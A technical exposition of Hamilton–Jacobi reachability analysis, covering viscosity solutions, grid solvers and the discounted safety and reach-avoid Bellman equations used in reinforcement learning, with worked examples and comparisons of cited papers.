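For a very short h, the first minimum is close to l(x). If V has derivatives, it changes during the step by about h times ∂V/∂t + ∇V·f(x, u, d). Subtracting V from both sides and letting h go to zero leaves

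min{ l(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V) } = 0, where H(x, p) = max over u, min over d, of p·f(x, u, d).

This is the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality*. Its parts have the following meanings:

- l − V is the amount by which the current margin exceeds the value, which is never negative.
- H, the *Hamiltonian*, is the rate at which the best control can raise V through the system's motion, against the worst disturbance.
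- ∂V/∂t is the change in V as time runs out while the state stays fixed. It is never negative, since less time remains in which to fail.
- The outer minimum requires at least one of the two expressions to be zero. If the worst moment lies ahead, V stays constant along the best path and the second expression is zero. If the worst moment is now, V = l.

The car example satisfies the equation. When the car is moving toward the wall and the horizon is long, V = p − v²/(2b). The slopes of V in p and v are then 1 and −v/b, and ∂V/∂t = 0. The distance changes at the rate −v, and full braking changes the speed at the rate −b, so H = −v + (v/b)b = 0, as required. When the car is moving away from the wall, V = p = l, so the first expression is zero, and H is the speed at which the car moves away.

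Computing H only requires choosing u and d for a single instant, often with a simple formula, instead of choosing whole signals.

### What happens at a kink

The equation contains a gradient, and V may not have one everywhere. Consider again the corridor with walls at y = 0 and y = 4 metres, and a robot that drifts with a wind of up to 0.1 m/s in either direction and has no control of its own. With s seconds left, the wind can carry it 0.1s metres towards the nearer wall, so

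V = min(y, 4 − y) − 0.1s.

The function peaks on the centre line, where its slope switches from +1 to −1.

Requiring the equation to hold everywhere except at kinks is not enough to determine V. For example, let W equal V except within 0.05s metres of the centre line, where W = 2 + 3|y − 2| − 0.3s. W is continuous, starts from the correct margin and satisfies the equation wherever it has a gradient. Yet with 10 seconds left, W is −1 on the centre line, which would mean the robot cannot be kept safe, although the wind can move it only 1 metre and the walls are 2 metres away.

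A *viscosity solution* must also pass a test at each kink. The test replaces the missing gradient with the gradients of smooth functions φ that touch the graph there:

- If φ touches from above, min{l − V, ∂φ/∂t + H(x, ∇φ)} must be at least 0.
- If φ touches from below, the same expression must be at most 0.

In the corridor, H = −0.1|p| for a slope p. Smooth functions that touch V's peak from above have slopes between −1 and 1 and a time derivative of 0.1, so the second expression is 0.1 − 0.1|p|. This is never negative, and l − V is positive. No smooth function can touch the peak from below, so V passes. W has a valley on the centre line, and a smooth function with slope 0 and time derivative 0.3 can touch it from below. The second expression is then positive, so W fails.

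The name "viscosity solution" comes from fluid mechanics. Adding a small smoothing term to the equation, similar to the viscosity of a liquid, removes the kinks in its solution, and the viscosity solution is the limit as that term shrinks to zero. Hirsch and colleagues prove that V is the only continuous function that passes the test and has the right values at time T. Their result covers x' = x + u, where the speed grows without bound as x grows, whereas the proofs of Mitchell and colleagues and of Margellos and Lygeros assume a bounded speed.

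### The 2005 theorem and its aircraft test

Mitchell and colleagues used a slightly different equation, ∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0. They derived it starting from a game that scores only the final state. In that game, the controller could avoid a failing score by driving through the failure set and out the other side before time ran out. To prevent this, they gave the disturbance an extra input between 0 and 1 that multiplies the dynamics. Setting this input to 0 freezes the system, so once the disturbance has forced the system into the failure set, it can keep the system there.

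The frozen system visits only states that the original one would have visited, so the extra input creates no new failures. In the Hamiltonian, the disturbance now multiplies H by the number from 0 to 1 that makes the result smallest, which is 1 if H is negative and 0 otherwise. This gives min{0, H}. The theorem states that the solution is zero or negative on the backward reachable tube and positive everywhere else. Under the paper's assumptions, the solution is also bounded and Lipschitz in both state and time. One earlier formulation by the same researchers could have discontinuous solutions, and another gave wrong answers for some nonconvex problems.

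The test problem has two aircraft with equal fixed speeds and limited turn rates, one of which tries to come too close to the other. Only the relative position and heading matter, so the state has three variables. Game theory gives exact points on the tube's boundary for this problem. Compared with about 240,000 of these points, the method's largest error was about one grid cell, and its average error was below 3 per cent of a cell.

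They then applied precomputed tubes to air traffic records from northern California and Nevada. Across about 1,600 cases, the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. In one of the conflicts, a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles entered the tube of a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco, and the air traffic controller resolved it by ordering the second aircraft to descend.

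### Adding a target

Margellos and Lygeros extended the freezing trick to reach-avoid problems, where the controller has to reach a target with r(x) > 0 without entering the failure set first. Here the control has the freezing input, because it wants to stop the clock once it has arrived. With the signs used here, their equation is

min{ l − V, ∂V/∂t + max{0, H} } = 0, with V(x, T) = min{r(x), l(x)}.

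The term l − V still keeps the value below the safety margin, and max{0, H} now lets the control freeze the system whenever further motion would lower the value. If the system must be in the target at the final time, freezing isn't allowed, and H replaces max{0, H}. Earlier reach-avoid methods had discontinuous Hamiltonians, which made them hard to solve numerically. In this formulation, both the Hamiltonian and the value are continuous.

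Margellos and Lygeros let the control respond to the disturbance, so their H takes the minimum over d outside the maximum over u, the reverse of the convention above. The two orders give the same value if control and disturbance appear in separate terms, but otherwise theirs can give a higher one.

In one simulation, two aircraft had flight plans that crossed. Each could vary its airspeed by 10 per cent and had to pass through a window in space and time despite winds of up to 12 m/s. The resulting reach-avoid sets excluded the conflict zone and states outside it from which an aircraft would end up there.

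The earlier rules for combining margins by minimum and maximum apply before the game is solved. They can fail when applied to finished value functions, so tasks can't always be split up and solved separately. Hirsch and colleagues give an example with x' = u + d, where u lies between 0 and 1 and d between −1 and 1. The system starts at −2 and succeeds if it enters the interval from −1 to 1 within 4 seconds or ends below 1. The disturbance can prevent the first outcome by pushing left and the second by pushing right, so both separate values are negative. But any path that ends at 1 or above has crossed the interval, so the system always succeeds and the combined task has a positive value.

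### States where V is exactly zero

According to the 2005 theorem, every state with V = 0 is doomed. A later update to the level set theorems by Hirsch and colleagues shows that this requires the disturbance's possible velocities to form a convex set, a condition described in the previous section that the original theorem omits.

The condition matters because V is defined by an infimum. When V = 0, the disturbance can hold the best achievable margin arbitrarily close to zero, but not necessarily at zero. Convexity ensures that some strategy attains the infimum, so the disturbance can hold the margin at exactly zero. Without convexity, the disturbance wins from some states with V = 0 and loses from others, as in the earlier example of the point that can slip past a forbidden spot.

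The update also corrects a common claim, found in some published theorems, that V = 0 counts as success for the controller if the target includes its boundary. Hirsch and colleagues refute this with a variant of the same example in which the spot is the target and the disturbance's sideways push, like the control's, can take any value from −1 to 1. The disturbance responds to the direction of the control's push in the first instant by then pushing the same way at full strength. The control can cancel the push from then on, but it can't undo the effect of the first instant. It can make the miss arbitrarily small, so V = 0, but it never reaches the spot.

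Mballo and colleagues also use closed targets and count zero as success, so their results need the same caution at states where V is zero. The classification of all other states stays the same. Hirsch and colleagues themselves write that practitioners need not worry about the issue immediately.

### Solving the equation on a grid

Few systems have a formula for V, so a program usually stores the values of V at the points of a regular grid. It begins with V = l at the end of the horizon and works backwards in small time steps. At each point it estimates the slopes of V from neighbouring values, evaluates H and updates V. For a tube, it also keeps the smaller of the old and new values, so V never rises as the horizon grows.

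Kinks need special treatment here too. On the centre line of the windy corridor, the slope is +1 to the left and −1 to the right. Their average is 0, which gives H = 0, as if the wind had no effect. The *Lax–Friedrichs* scheme, which Mitchell describes, adds a smoothing term. In this example, the term is half the wind speed times the change in slope from left to right, or 0.05 × (−2) = −0.1. The peak then correctly falls by 0.1 metres for each extra second of horizon. Too much smoothing rounds off sharp corners of the tube, and too little makes the calculation unstable.

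If V is continuous, interpolation can locate the boundary more precisely than the grid spacing. If V is 0.3 at one point and −0.7 at the next, the boundary lies about 30 per cent of the way between them. Interpolation works poorly where V is too steep. For x' = x + u with T = 10 and x in metres, V falls from 1 to −10 within half a millimetre, which looks the same as a jump on a grid with 1-centimetre spacing. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the numerical error can have either sign even for well-behaved problems, so the computed tube may be slightly too small.

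The main obstacle is the number of grid points. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 values, three need a million and six need a trillion, which take up 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. A finer grid also requires shorter time steps, because the calculation becomes unstable if information travels too far in one step. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could solve problems with up to three variables interactively, and problems with four or five were slow but feasible.

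Within those dimensions, faster hardware has since made it possible to recompute the whole tube while a robot is moving. Weekly and Bayen (2026) wrote a solver for graphics processors that does this, described in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*. On a workstation card, it solves the two-aircraft problem in 8.9 milliseconds, or 112 times a second, with 51 points per variable. On an embedded computer of the kind that robots carry, it runs 66 times a second with 41 points per variable. A robot can therefore update its tube when the wind or the obstacles change, whereas earlier systems relied on a tube computed in advance.

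They also simulated six quadcopters fighting wildfires in shifting wind. A single 4-millisecond calculation determined which aircraft could reach each part of a 20-by-20-kilometre region first, and which parts none could reach within ten minutes.

A fast solver still has numerical error. For the two-aircraft problem, the solver's tube differed from that of an established program by 4 cells out of about 11,200. For a pursuit problem with four variables, its tube was more than 7 per cent smaller. Most of that gap came from how each program extends V beyond the edge of the grid, which matters if the tube touches the edge, and the rest from the amount of smoothing. When both settings matched, the difference fell below 1 per cent. A user who relies on the tube for safety would need to check these settings, or choose a grid large enough that the tube stays away from the edges.

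The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables. With four variables, going from 31 to 51 points per variable raises the number of cells by a factor of 7 and the solution time from 16 to 222 milliseconds. With six variables and 31 points each, the grid would have 961 times as many cells as with four. If the time per cell stayed the same, the solution would take about 16 seconds instead of 16 milliseconds, which is too slow for a control loop. For more than four variables, Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods, such as splitting the system into smaller parts or training a neural network to approximate V.

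## Why discount the future, and what does it distort?

A grid program starts from V = l, but a neural network starts from random values and updates them repeatedly. Over an infinite horizon, these updates may not lead to the right answer, because the equation behind them has many solutions. Discounting gives later margins less weight, which leaves only one solution but makes some doomed states look safe.

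### An update with many solutions

When time advances in steps, the infinite-horizon value satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max V(next state) },

where max stands for the best control against the worst disturbance. *Value iteration* takes a candidate function, computes the right-hand side at every state and repeats the process with the result.

Suppose that l lies between −L and L. The constant function −2L is then a false solution. The best next value is −2L, which is below every margin, so the update returns −2L. Akametalu and colleagues point out that the same is true of every constant below −L. Less obviously, if V solves the equation, so does min{V, c} for any number c. With c = 0, every safe state has the value 0, and the function no longer measures how safe each one is.

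Without discounting, the update corrects estimates that are too high but may never correct those that are too low. Suppose a car is parked 30 metres from the wall with its engine off, so its next state is the same as its current one. The update is then V ← min{30, V}. A starting value of 40 drops to 30 after one update, but a starting value of −5 stays at −5 however often the program repeats the update.

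An update that is a *contraction* doesn't have this problem. It multiplies the largest difference between any two candidate functions by at most a fixed factor below 1. There can't be two solutions, because the update would leave both unchanged and so wouldn't shrink the difference between them. Repeating the update from any starting function converges to the one solution. The undiscounted safety update never increases the largest difference, but it may not reduce it. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, call such an update nonexpansive.

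Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a controller by trial and error, usually maximises a discounted sum of rewards. Its standard update is a contraction because it multiplies the next state's value by a discount factor γ below 1. Safety depends on a minimum rather than a sum, and a minimum is harder to discount correctly.

### Shifting the margin before discounting

Multiplying the margin at time t by e^(−λt), where λ > 0 is the *discount rate*, makes negative margins count for less the later they occur, as intended. But it also shrinks positive margins towards zero. Because the value is the minimum over all times, a robot that stays 5 metres from every obstacle forever would get a value of 0.

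Akametalu and colleagues therefore subtract L from the margin before discounting and add it back afterwards. For a single path, their value is

Z = L + the infimum over t ≥ 0 of (l(x(t)) − L) e^(−λt),

and the controller and the disturbance play the same game over it as before. Because l − L is never positive, discounting can only raise it. The robot's value is now 5, as it should be, because the smallest term is the one at t = 0.

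In effect, discounting moves every future margin towards L, the best possible margin. With L = 10 and λ = 0.1 per second, a margin of −6 that occurs after 2 seconds counts as 10 − 16e^(−0.2) = −3.1. With λ = 0.5 per second, it counts as +4.1, so the failure is treated as safe.

For time steps of length Δt, let γ = e^(−λΔt). The update becomes

Z(x) = min{ l(x), (1 − γ)L + γ max Z(next state) }.

To see that this is a contraction, take two candidates that differ by at most D at any state:

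- On a grid, the value at the next state is a weighted average of values at nearby grid points, so the two averages differ by at most D.
- Choosing the best control and the worst disturbance for each candidate keeps the difference within D.
- Multiplying by γ reduces it to γD, and the term (1 − γ)L is the same for both.
- Taking the minimum with the same margin l can't increase it.

After k updates, the two candidates differ by at most γ^k D.

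Z is also continuous if the margin and the dynamics are Lipschitz. Akametalu and colleagues state this without a detailed proof, but the argument is short. Margins after time t can change Z by at most 2Le^(−λt), so a calculation that stops at time t comes within that distance of Z at every state. Its result is continuous because its horizon is finite. The bound shrinks to zero as t grows, so Z is a uniform limit of continuous functions and is therefore continuous.

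The differential equation changes as well. In place of the variational inequality of the previous section, Z solves

min{ l − Z, H(x, ∇Z) + λ(L − Z) } = 0.

The equation has no time derivative because the horizon is infinite. The new term λ(L − Z) is never negative. Until the worst moment, V stays constant along the best path, while Z falls at the rate λ(L − Z).

### Bounds on the doomed states

Discounting only raises the terms in the infimum, so Z is never below V. If Z is negative, the state is doomed. But a doomed state can also have a positive Z if its failure is far enough in the future.

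A threshold can exclude such states if failure can't take arbitrarily long. Suppose that the disturbance can force every doomed state into failure within τ seconds. At the moment of failure the margin is at most 0, so

Z ≤ L + (0 − L)e^(−λτ) = L(1 − e^(−λτ)).

Any state with a larger Z is safe, so the true boundary of the safe set lies between the level sets of Z at zero and at this threshold.

Akametalu and colleagues tested the bounds on a *double integrator*, a point on a line whose acceleration is the control. Its position had to stay between 0 and 4 and its velocity between −3 and 3, with an acceleration of at most 2 in either direction. This is the braking car with a wall at each end and a speed limit. They computed Z on a 161 × 161 grid for λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, with τ = 2. In both cases, the zero level enclosed more than the exact safe set and the threshold level enclosed less. Both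 levels were closer to the exact boundary for λ = 0.1.

The thresholds were 18 per cent of L for λ = 0.1 and 33 per cent for λ = 0.2. If L is the largest distance on the grid, about 2.24, the thresholds are 0.41 and 0.74. No state in the permitted box has a margin above 2, so the larger threshold excludes a considerable part of the box.

They also started value iteration from zero everywhere. With λ = 0.1, the result differed by 0.0003 from that of the usual start. Without discounting, the zero start failed because of the false solutions. A value that starts at zero can't rise above zero, so no safe state can reach its positive value.

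Freedom to choose the starting values can also save time. Solving the double integrator on a coarse grid and starting the fine grid from that solution took 0.24 seconds in total, against 1.11 seconds for the fine grid alone. The same method saved almost nothing for the two-aircraft pursuit problem on the largest grid, taking 351 seconds instead of 352. Reusing an old solution after the model changed helped more on that problem. It cut the time from 417 to 309 seconds when the evading aircraft became more agile, but barely reduced it when the pursuer became more agile.

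### The unstable example again

The earlier example has dynamics x' = x + u, with u between −1 and 1. Failure means x > 2, and l = 2 − x, clipped at ±10. The true boundary is x = 1, where V jumps from 1 to −10. Discounting removes this jump but moves the boundary.

Suppose that the system starts at x = 1 + a with a > 0. The best control is again u = −1, so the margin is 1 − ae^t until it reaches −10. Therefore

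Z = 10 − the largest value over t of e^(−λt) min(9 + ae^t, 20).

For λ below 1, the expression before clipping is the sum of a decaying and a growing exponential. Such a sum is largest at one end of the interval. At the start it equals 9 + a. Clipping begins when ae^t = 11, and there it equals 20(a/11)^λ. After that it only falls. This gives

Z = 10 − max{ 9 + a, 20(a/11)^λ }.

Z is positive as long as both numbers in the braces are below 10, so it crosses zero at x = 1 + min(1, 11 · 2^(−1/λ)).

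| Discount rate λ (per second) | x at which Z = 0 | Slope of Z just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00001 | −47,700 |
| 0.1 | 1.011 | −93 |
| 0.2 | 1.34 | −5.8 |
| 0.3 | 2 | −1 |

The function for λ = 0.2 would be easy for a network to fit, but its boundary is in the wrong place. At x = 1.2, the system fails after 1.6 seconds whatever the controller does, but Z is +0.8, the same as the current margin. With λ = 0.1, Z is −3.4 there. With λ = 0.3, the boundary is the edge of the failure set itself, so the function marks only states that have already failed as unsafe. As λ approaches zero, the boundary moves to the correct place, but the jump returns.

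With discounting, the clipping level L affects the zero crossing, which it doesn't in the undiscounted problem. Discounting pulls future values towards L, so a larger L hides more of what happens later. Lowering L from 10 to 2 moves the zero crossing for λ = 0.2 from 1.34 to 1.09.

The threshold on Z is of little use in this example because the time to failure grows without limit as x approaches 1 from above. A designer could settle for catching only the states from 1.01 upwards, which fail within 4.6 seconds. For λ = 0.1, the threshold is then about 3.7, which rejects every state above −1.7, including the safe states between −1.7 and 1.

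### The discounted safety Bellman equation

The version that most learning methods now use comes from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*. Their equation is

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max V(next state) }.

The discounted update is a weighted average of the current margin and the undiscounted update. Setting γ = 0 leaves only the margin, and letting γ approach 1 recovers the original value. The update is a contraction for the same reason as before: (1 − γ)l is the same for every candidate, the minimum and maximum can't increase the difference between two candidates, and the factor γ shrinks it. For the parked car, each update multiplies the difference from 30 by γ, so a starting value of −5 now converges to 30 instead of persisting.

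Fisac and colleagues checked the results of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, against exact and numerical solutions. They also learned safe sets and controllers for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, about three times the practical limit for grids. The equation is still in use: *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build a combined value for task and safety. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies discounted reachability to vehicles.

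The relation to the 2018 formulation is clearer after a small rearrangement. The equation is the same as

V(x) = min{ l(x), (1 − γ) l(x) + γ max V(next state) }.

This update differs from the one for Z only in that discounting moves the future value towards the current margin l instead of the best possible margin L. Since l is at most L, the 2019 value lies between the true value and Z for the same γ, so the threshold L(1 − e^(−λτ)) works for it too. Any error is still upwards, which makes a state look safer than it is.

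A path of a few steps is enough to show the error. Suppose that the margins are 1, then 2, then −2 forever, and that the controller has no choice. Failure is certain, and the true value of the first state is −2. The discounted values follow by working backwards:

- From the third state on, both terms of the average are −2, so the value is −2.
- The second state has the value (1 − γ)2 + γ(−2) = 2 − 4γ.
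- The first state has the value (1 − γ)1 + γ min{1, 2 − 4γ}.

With γ = 0.5, the first state's value is +0.5 and the second's is 0, so the first state looks safe even though it is two steps from certain failure. With γ = 0.9, the values are −1.34 and −1.6, both correctly negative. The first state's value changes sign at γ ≈ 0.64.

| γ | True value | 2019 equation | Z with L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
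| 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −2 | −1.34 | −1.24 |
| 0.99 | −2 | −1.93 | −1.92 |

This contradicts *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which describes the learned approximation of the safe set as conservative. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) proves that its own discounted value for reach-avoid problems is conservative for every γ, but notes that the safety-only version has no such guarantee.

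Discounting gives weight to the possibility that an episode ends early, so its effect depends on whether an early ending counts as success. It lowers the value in a reach-avoid problem, where a robot that stops before reaching its target has not succeeded, and raises the value in a pure safety problem, where a robot that stops before it crashes has succeeded.

A higher γ limits the error to more distant failures but does not remove it. Suppose the margin is 1 for n steps and −2 from then on. The first state's value is then 1 − 3γ^n, which wrongly indicates safety once γ^n falls below 1/3. With γ = 0.9, this happens when the failure is 11 steps away, and with γ = 0.99, when it is 110 steps away. Shallower failures are missed at shorter distances. If the margin drops only to −0.1, the sign is wrong from 10 steps away even with γ = 0.99.

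Solanki and colleagues state that discounting a minimum over time gives late events less weight, so the exact set is recovered only as the discounting vanishes. Other ways of discounting, covered in the next section, keep the boundary exact.

### Is γ a probability of continuing?

Several papers, including those by Hsu and colleagues and Rao and colleagues, interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends and the outcome is the current margin. Otherwise, the outcome is the minimum of that margin and the future value. This suggests that V is the smallest margin one should expect before the episode randomly ends.

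The same short path shows that this is not quite true. With γ = 0.5, the episode ends at the first state with probability 0.5 and at the second with probability 0.25. The smallest margin so far is 1 in both cases. With the remaining probability of 0.25 the path reaches the failure, and the smallest margin is −2. The expected smallest margin is therefore

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.25,

but the equation gives 0.5.

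The discrepancy arises at the second state. If the episode ends there, the equation uses a margin of 2, although the path has already passed through a state with margin 1. It averages 2 and −2 to get 0, and only then takes the minimum of that result and the first margin. It should instead limit the 2 to 1 before averaging, which gives −0.5. Taking the minimum after averaging never gives a lower result than taking it before, so the equation's value is always at least the expected smallest margin. On this path, the gap is γ(1 − γ), which is 0.25 for γ = 0.5 and 0.09 for γ = 0.9.

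The interpretation is exact when the margin never rises along the path, because the latest margin is then also the smallest. This holds for x' = x + u above the boundary, where the 2019 value approaches the average margin at a random stopping time as the time steps shrink. For λ = 0.2, integrating along the escape path gives a zero crossing at about 1.00002, compared with 1.34 for Z. The slope at the crossing is about −8,900, so the function is almost as hard to fit as one with a jump.

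Discounting is also exact when the margin is replaced by a label that is 1 for safe states and 0 for failures. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, use such a label for robots that must adapt to an unfamiliar task while still uncertain which task it is. They multiply the labels along the path, so the product is 1 until the first violation and 0 from then on. They prove that the discounted value equals the probability of no violation before the episode ends at a random time.

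On the short path, this probability is 1 − γ², or 0.75 for γ = 0.5. Failure is still certain if the episode continues, and the probability doesn't measure how severe the failure would be. The value is also never negative, so separating safe from doomed states requires a threshold between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a state 100 steps from certain failure has a value of 0.63.

### Raising γ during training

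A low γ makes learning fast and stable but the answer less accurate, so a common compromise is to start low and raise γ towards 1 during training. In *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the discounted baseline for humanoid robots starts at γ = 0.9 and ends at 0.99. Hsu and colleagues found that neural networks could approximate the reach-avoid value as long as γ rose slowly.

The parked car shows why raising γ in stages can help. Its correct value is 30 for every γ, and its starting value of −5 is wrong by 35. Reducing the error to 0.35 takes 459 updates at γ = 0.99 but only 44 at γ = 0.9, and raising γ afterwards doesn't change the result. For states near a failure, the correct value changes with γ, so their values need more updates in the later stages.

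The table compares three drawbacks. The third column applies when a network's fitting error is at most ε in each update. If the largest total error before an update is e, the largest after it is at most γe + ε, so the errors can build up to ε/(1 − γ). The last column uses the path with margin 1 before the failure and −2 after it.

| γ | Updates to cut the starting error tenfold | Largest build-up of fitting errors | Steps to failure at which the sign becomes wrong |
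|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 10ε | 11 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 100ε | 110 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 | 1,000ε | 1,099 |

Each extra 9 in γ extends the effective horizon about tenfold and makes the other two drawbacks about ten times as large. The same factor, 1/(1 − γ), also affects when to stop training. At γ = 0.99, an update that changes no value by more than 0.001 guarantees only that the remaining error is at most 0.1. Chen and colleagues describe this as a coupling between stability and accuracy and use multi-step targets to weaken it.

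The value function is also most optimistic early in training, when γ is low, so a robot that uses it as a safety filter while exploring would get warnings too late. With the reach-avoid value of Hsu and colleagues, the early errors are instead conservative, so in theory even a low γ gives a usable filter if the learned function is accurate.

Finally, γ applies at each step, so its effect over time depends on the step rate. At 10 steps per second, γ = 0.99 corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.1 per second, and a failure 2 seconds away keeps 82 per cent of its weight. At 100 steps per second, the same γ corresponds to a rate of about 1 per second, and the weight falls to 13 per cent. A developer who increases the step rate tenfold has to raise γ to about 0.999 to keep the same discount rate per second.

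## Can discounting leave the reach-avoid set exact?

Both discounted updates in the previous section mix the future value with either the best possible margin L or the current margin. Either margin can be positive when the future value is negative, so the updates can label a state safe when failure is unavoidable. Shrinking the future value towards zero instead preserves its sign. For reach-avoid problems, this method gives the exact set at every discount factor, but the values near the set's boundary can become too small to learn. For pure avoidance problems, it gives every safe state the value 0.

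### The 2021 equation

The function r(x) is positive on the target, and l(x) is the safety margin. In discrete time and without a disturbance, the undiscounted reach-avoid value satisfies the equation that Hsu and colleagues started from:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max{ r(x), max V(next state) } }.

The controller either stops now and scores r(x) or continues, whichever is better, and the current margin caps the result.

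Like the safety equation, this one has false solutions. Suppose a robot is stuck outside its target, with r = −1 and l = 2. Its true value is −1, but the update V ← min{2, max{−1, V}} leaves every number from −1 to 2 unchanged. A starting value of 1 would persist and would wrongly imply that the robot will reach its target. In the pure safety problem, only estimates that were too low could persist.

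Hsu and colleagues restored a unique solution by averaging with the outcome of stopping immediately:

V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ r(x), l(x) } + γ min{ l(x), max{ r(x), max V(next state) } }.

The stuck robot's value now converges to −1. But suppose another robot needs k steps to reach its target, with r = −1 on the way, r = 1 once it arrives and stays, and l = 2 throughout. Its value is 2γ^k − 1, which is positive only while γ^k is above 1/2. With γ = 0.9, the robot counts as successful from at most 6 steps away, and with γ = 0.99 from at most 68, although no obstacle blocks it. Hsu and colleagues proved that the computed set grows with γ and approaches the true one as γ goes to 1. The proof of convergence assumes that the true set has a nonempty interior and that V is not constant around any point where V = 0.

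Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up rewards for arriving and penalties for collisions, served as the baseline. It needed a well-chosen penalty. When two thin obstacles blocked the way, its policies failed to steer around them from the region below, while the reach-avoid version gave the right outcome almost everywhere.

Neural networks introduced further errors, because they sometimes predicted success where the learned policy failed. The rate of these false successes was 6.6 per cent for a simulated car with a fixed speed and a limited turning rate, 7.9 per cent for a car that turned more slowly, and 20 per cent for a lunar lander with six state variables. The conservative theorem applies to the exact solution of the equation, not to a network's approximation of it. For the cars, simulating the learned policy from the state in question removed the false successes, as it must if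 the simulator is accurate.

### Multiplying by γ^t

In their 2022 paper on infinite-horizon games, Li and colleagues put the discount inside the score. A path that stops at step t scores

min{ γ^t r(x_t), the minimum of γ^τ l(x_τ) for τ ≤ t },

and V is the best score over all stopping times, under the best control and the worst disturbance. A score is positive exactly when r(x_t) and every margin up to then are positive, because the factors γ^t are positive. The states with V > 0 therefore form the exact reach-avoid set for every γ between 0 and 1. The 2022 theorem also includes γ = 0, but the argument fails there because every factor after the first is zero. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, leave that case out.

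For the robot that is k steps from its target, the new value is γ^k. The table uses γ = 0.9.

| Steps to target | Undiscounted value | 2021 equation | Multiplying by γ^t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.005 |
| never arrives | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In this example, the 2021 value is twice the new value, minus 1, so the two functions contain the same information. The new function is exact because a robot that never arrives gets 0, which is also the boundary value. A robot 50 steps away is still hard to tell from one that never arrives, since their values differ by only 0.005.

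To get the update, separate stopping now from stopping later. Stopping now scores min{r(x), l(x)}. Stopping later scores the smaller of l(x) and γ times the next state's value, because every later factor contains one extra γ. Taking the better option gives

V(x) = max over u, min over d, of min{ l(x), max{ r(x), γ V(next state) } }.

The update is a contraction with factor γ for the same reason as the earlier discounted updates, and V is its only bounded solution.

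The new method removes the need to raise γ in stages. According to the 2024 paper, it needs 1/N of the time the older method takes to solve N problems with increasing γ. This estimate holds if each problem takes equally long and the chosen γ leaves values large enough to use.

### When the discounted value is Lipschitz

Discounting also limits how steep V can be. As in the finite-horizon bound, two paths that start a distance D apart can separate, here to at most L_f^t D after t steps, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of one step of the dynamics. Let L be the larger of the Lipschitz constants of r and l. The discounted scores then differ by at most

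L (γL_f)^t D.

If γL_f is below 1, this is never more than LD, so V has Lipschitz constant L. It is no steeper than the functions the designer supplied, even over an infinite horizon.

Li and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the system

x_next = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.5.

This is the earlier unstable example with an added disturbance and time steps of 0.01 seconds. The target is x < −1 and failure is x ≤ −2, so r = −(x + 1) and l = x + 2, both clipped at ±10.

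The best control for reaching the target from the right is u = −1, and the worst disturbance is d = 0.5. Together they give x_next = 1.01x − 0.005, which leaves x = 0.5 unchanged. Any other state's distance from 0.5 grows by 1 per cent per step, so states to the left of 0.5 move left, while states to the right move right and never return. The reach-avoid set therefore runs from −2 to 0.5.

Without discounting, a state just left of x = 0.5 has a value of about 0.5, because the system eventually passes near x = −1.5, where r and l are both 0.5. At x = 0.5 the system can't get any closer to the target, so the value is r = −1.5. V therefore jumps by about 2 at x = 0.5.

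With discounting, the arrival still counts, but it shrinks with the time it takes. For a start at 0.5 − a and γ of at least 0.97, the value is approximately

V = 0.5 (a/2)^p, where p = ln(1/γ) / ln(1.01).

To the right of 0.5, every r along the path is negative, but γ^t r approaches zero, so V = 0.

| Start x | Steps to target | V for γ = 0.95 | V for γ = 0.99 | V for γ = 0.999 | Undiscounted V |
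|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 | 0.0004 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 273 | 0.0000001 | 0.024 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 0.49 | 504 | below 10⁻¹² | 0.0024 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 or more | never | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 or less |

The theorem guarantees that V is Lipschitz for γ below 1/1.01, or about 0.99009. The formula shows that this limit is sharp. At the limit, p = 1 and V rises linearly from the boundary. For larger γ, p is below 1 and the slope at the boundary is infinite, so V is no longer Lipschitz. With γ = 0.999, V is continuous, but it climbs from 0 to about 0.12 within a millionth of a unit of the boundary. This would be almost as hard for a network to fit as the original jump.

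### Late arrivals are hard to recognise

A γ low enough to make V Lipschitz discounts future events at least as fast as neighbouring paths can separate. In the example, this means the weight falls by about 63 per cent every second. The path starting at 0.49 takes 5 seconds to arrive, and by then less than 1 per cent of the weight remains.

Suppose a network's error is at most 0.01, so a designer accepts only states with a computed value above 0.01. With γ = 0.99, true values fall below 0.01 from about x = 0.46 onwards, and the designer loses only a narrow strip of the reach-avoid set. With γ = 0.95, true values fall below 0.01 from about x = −0.43 onwards, and the designer loses more than a third of the set. In theory the set is exact for both values of γ, but a usable approximation needs γ close to the Lipschitz limit.

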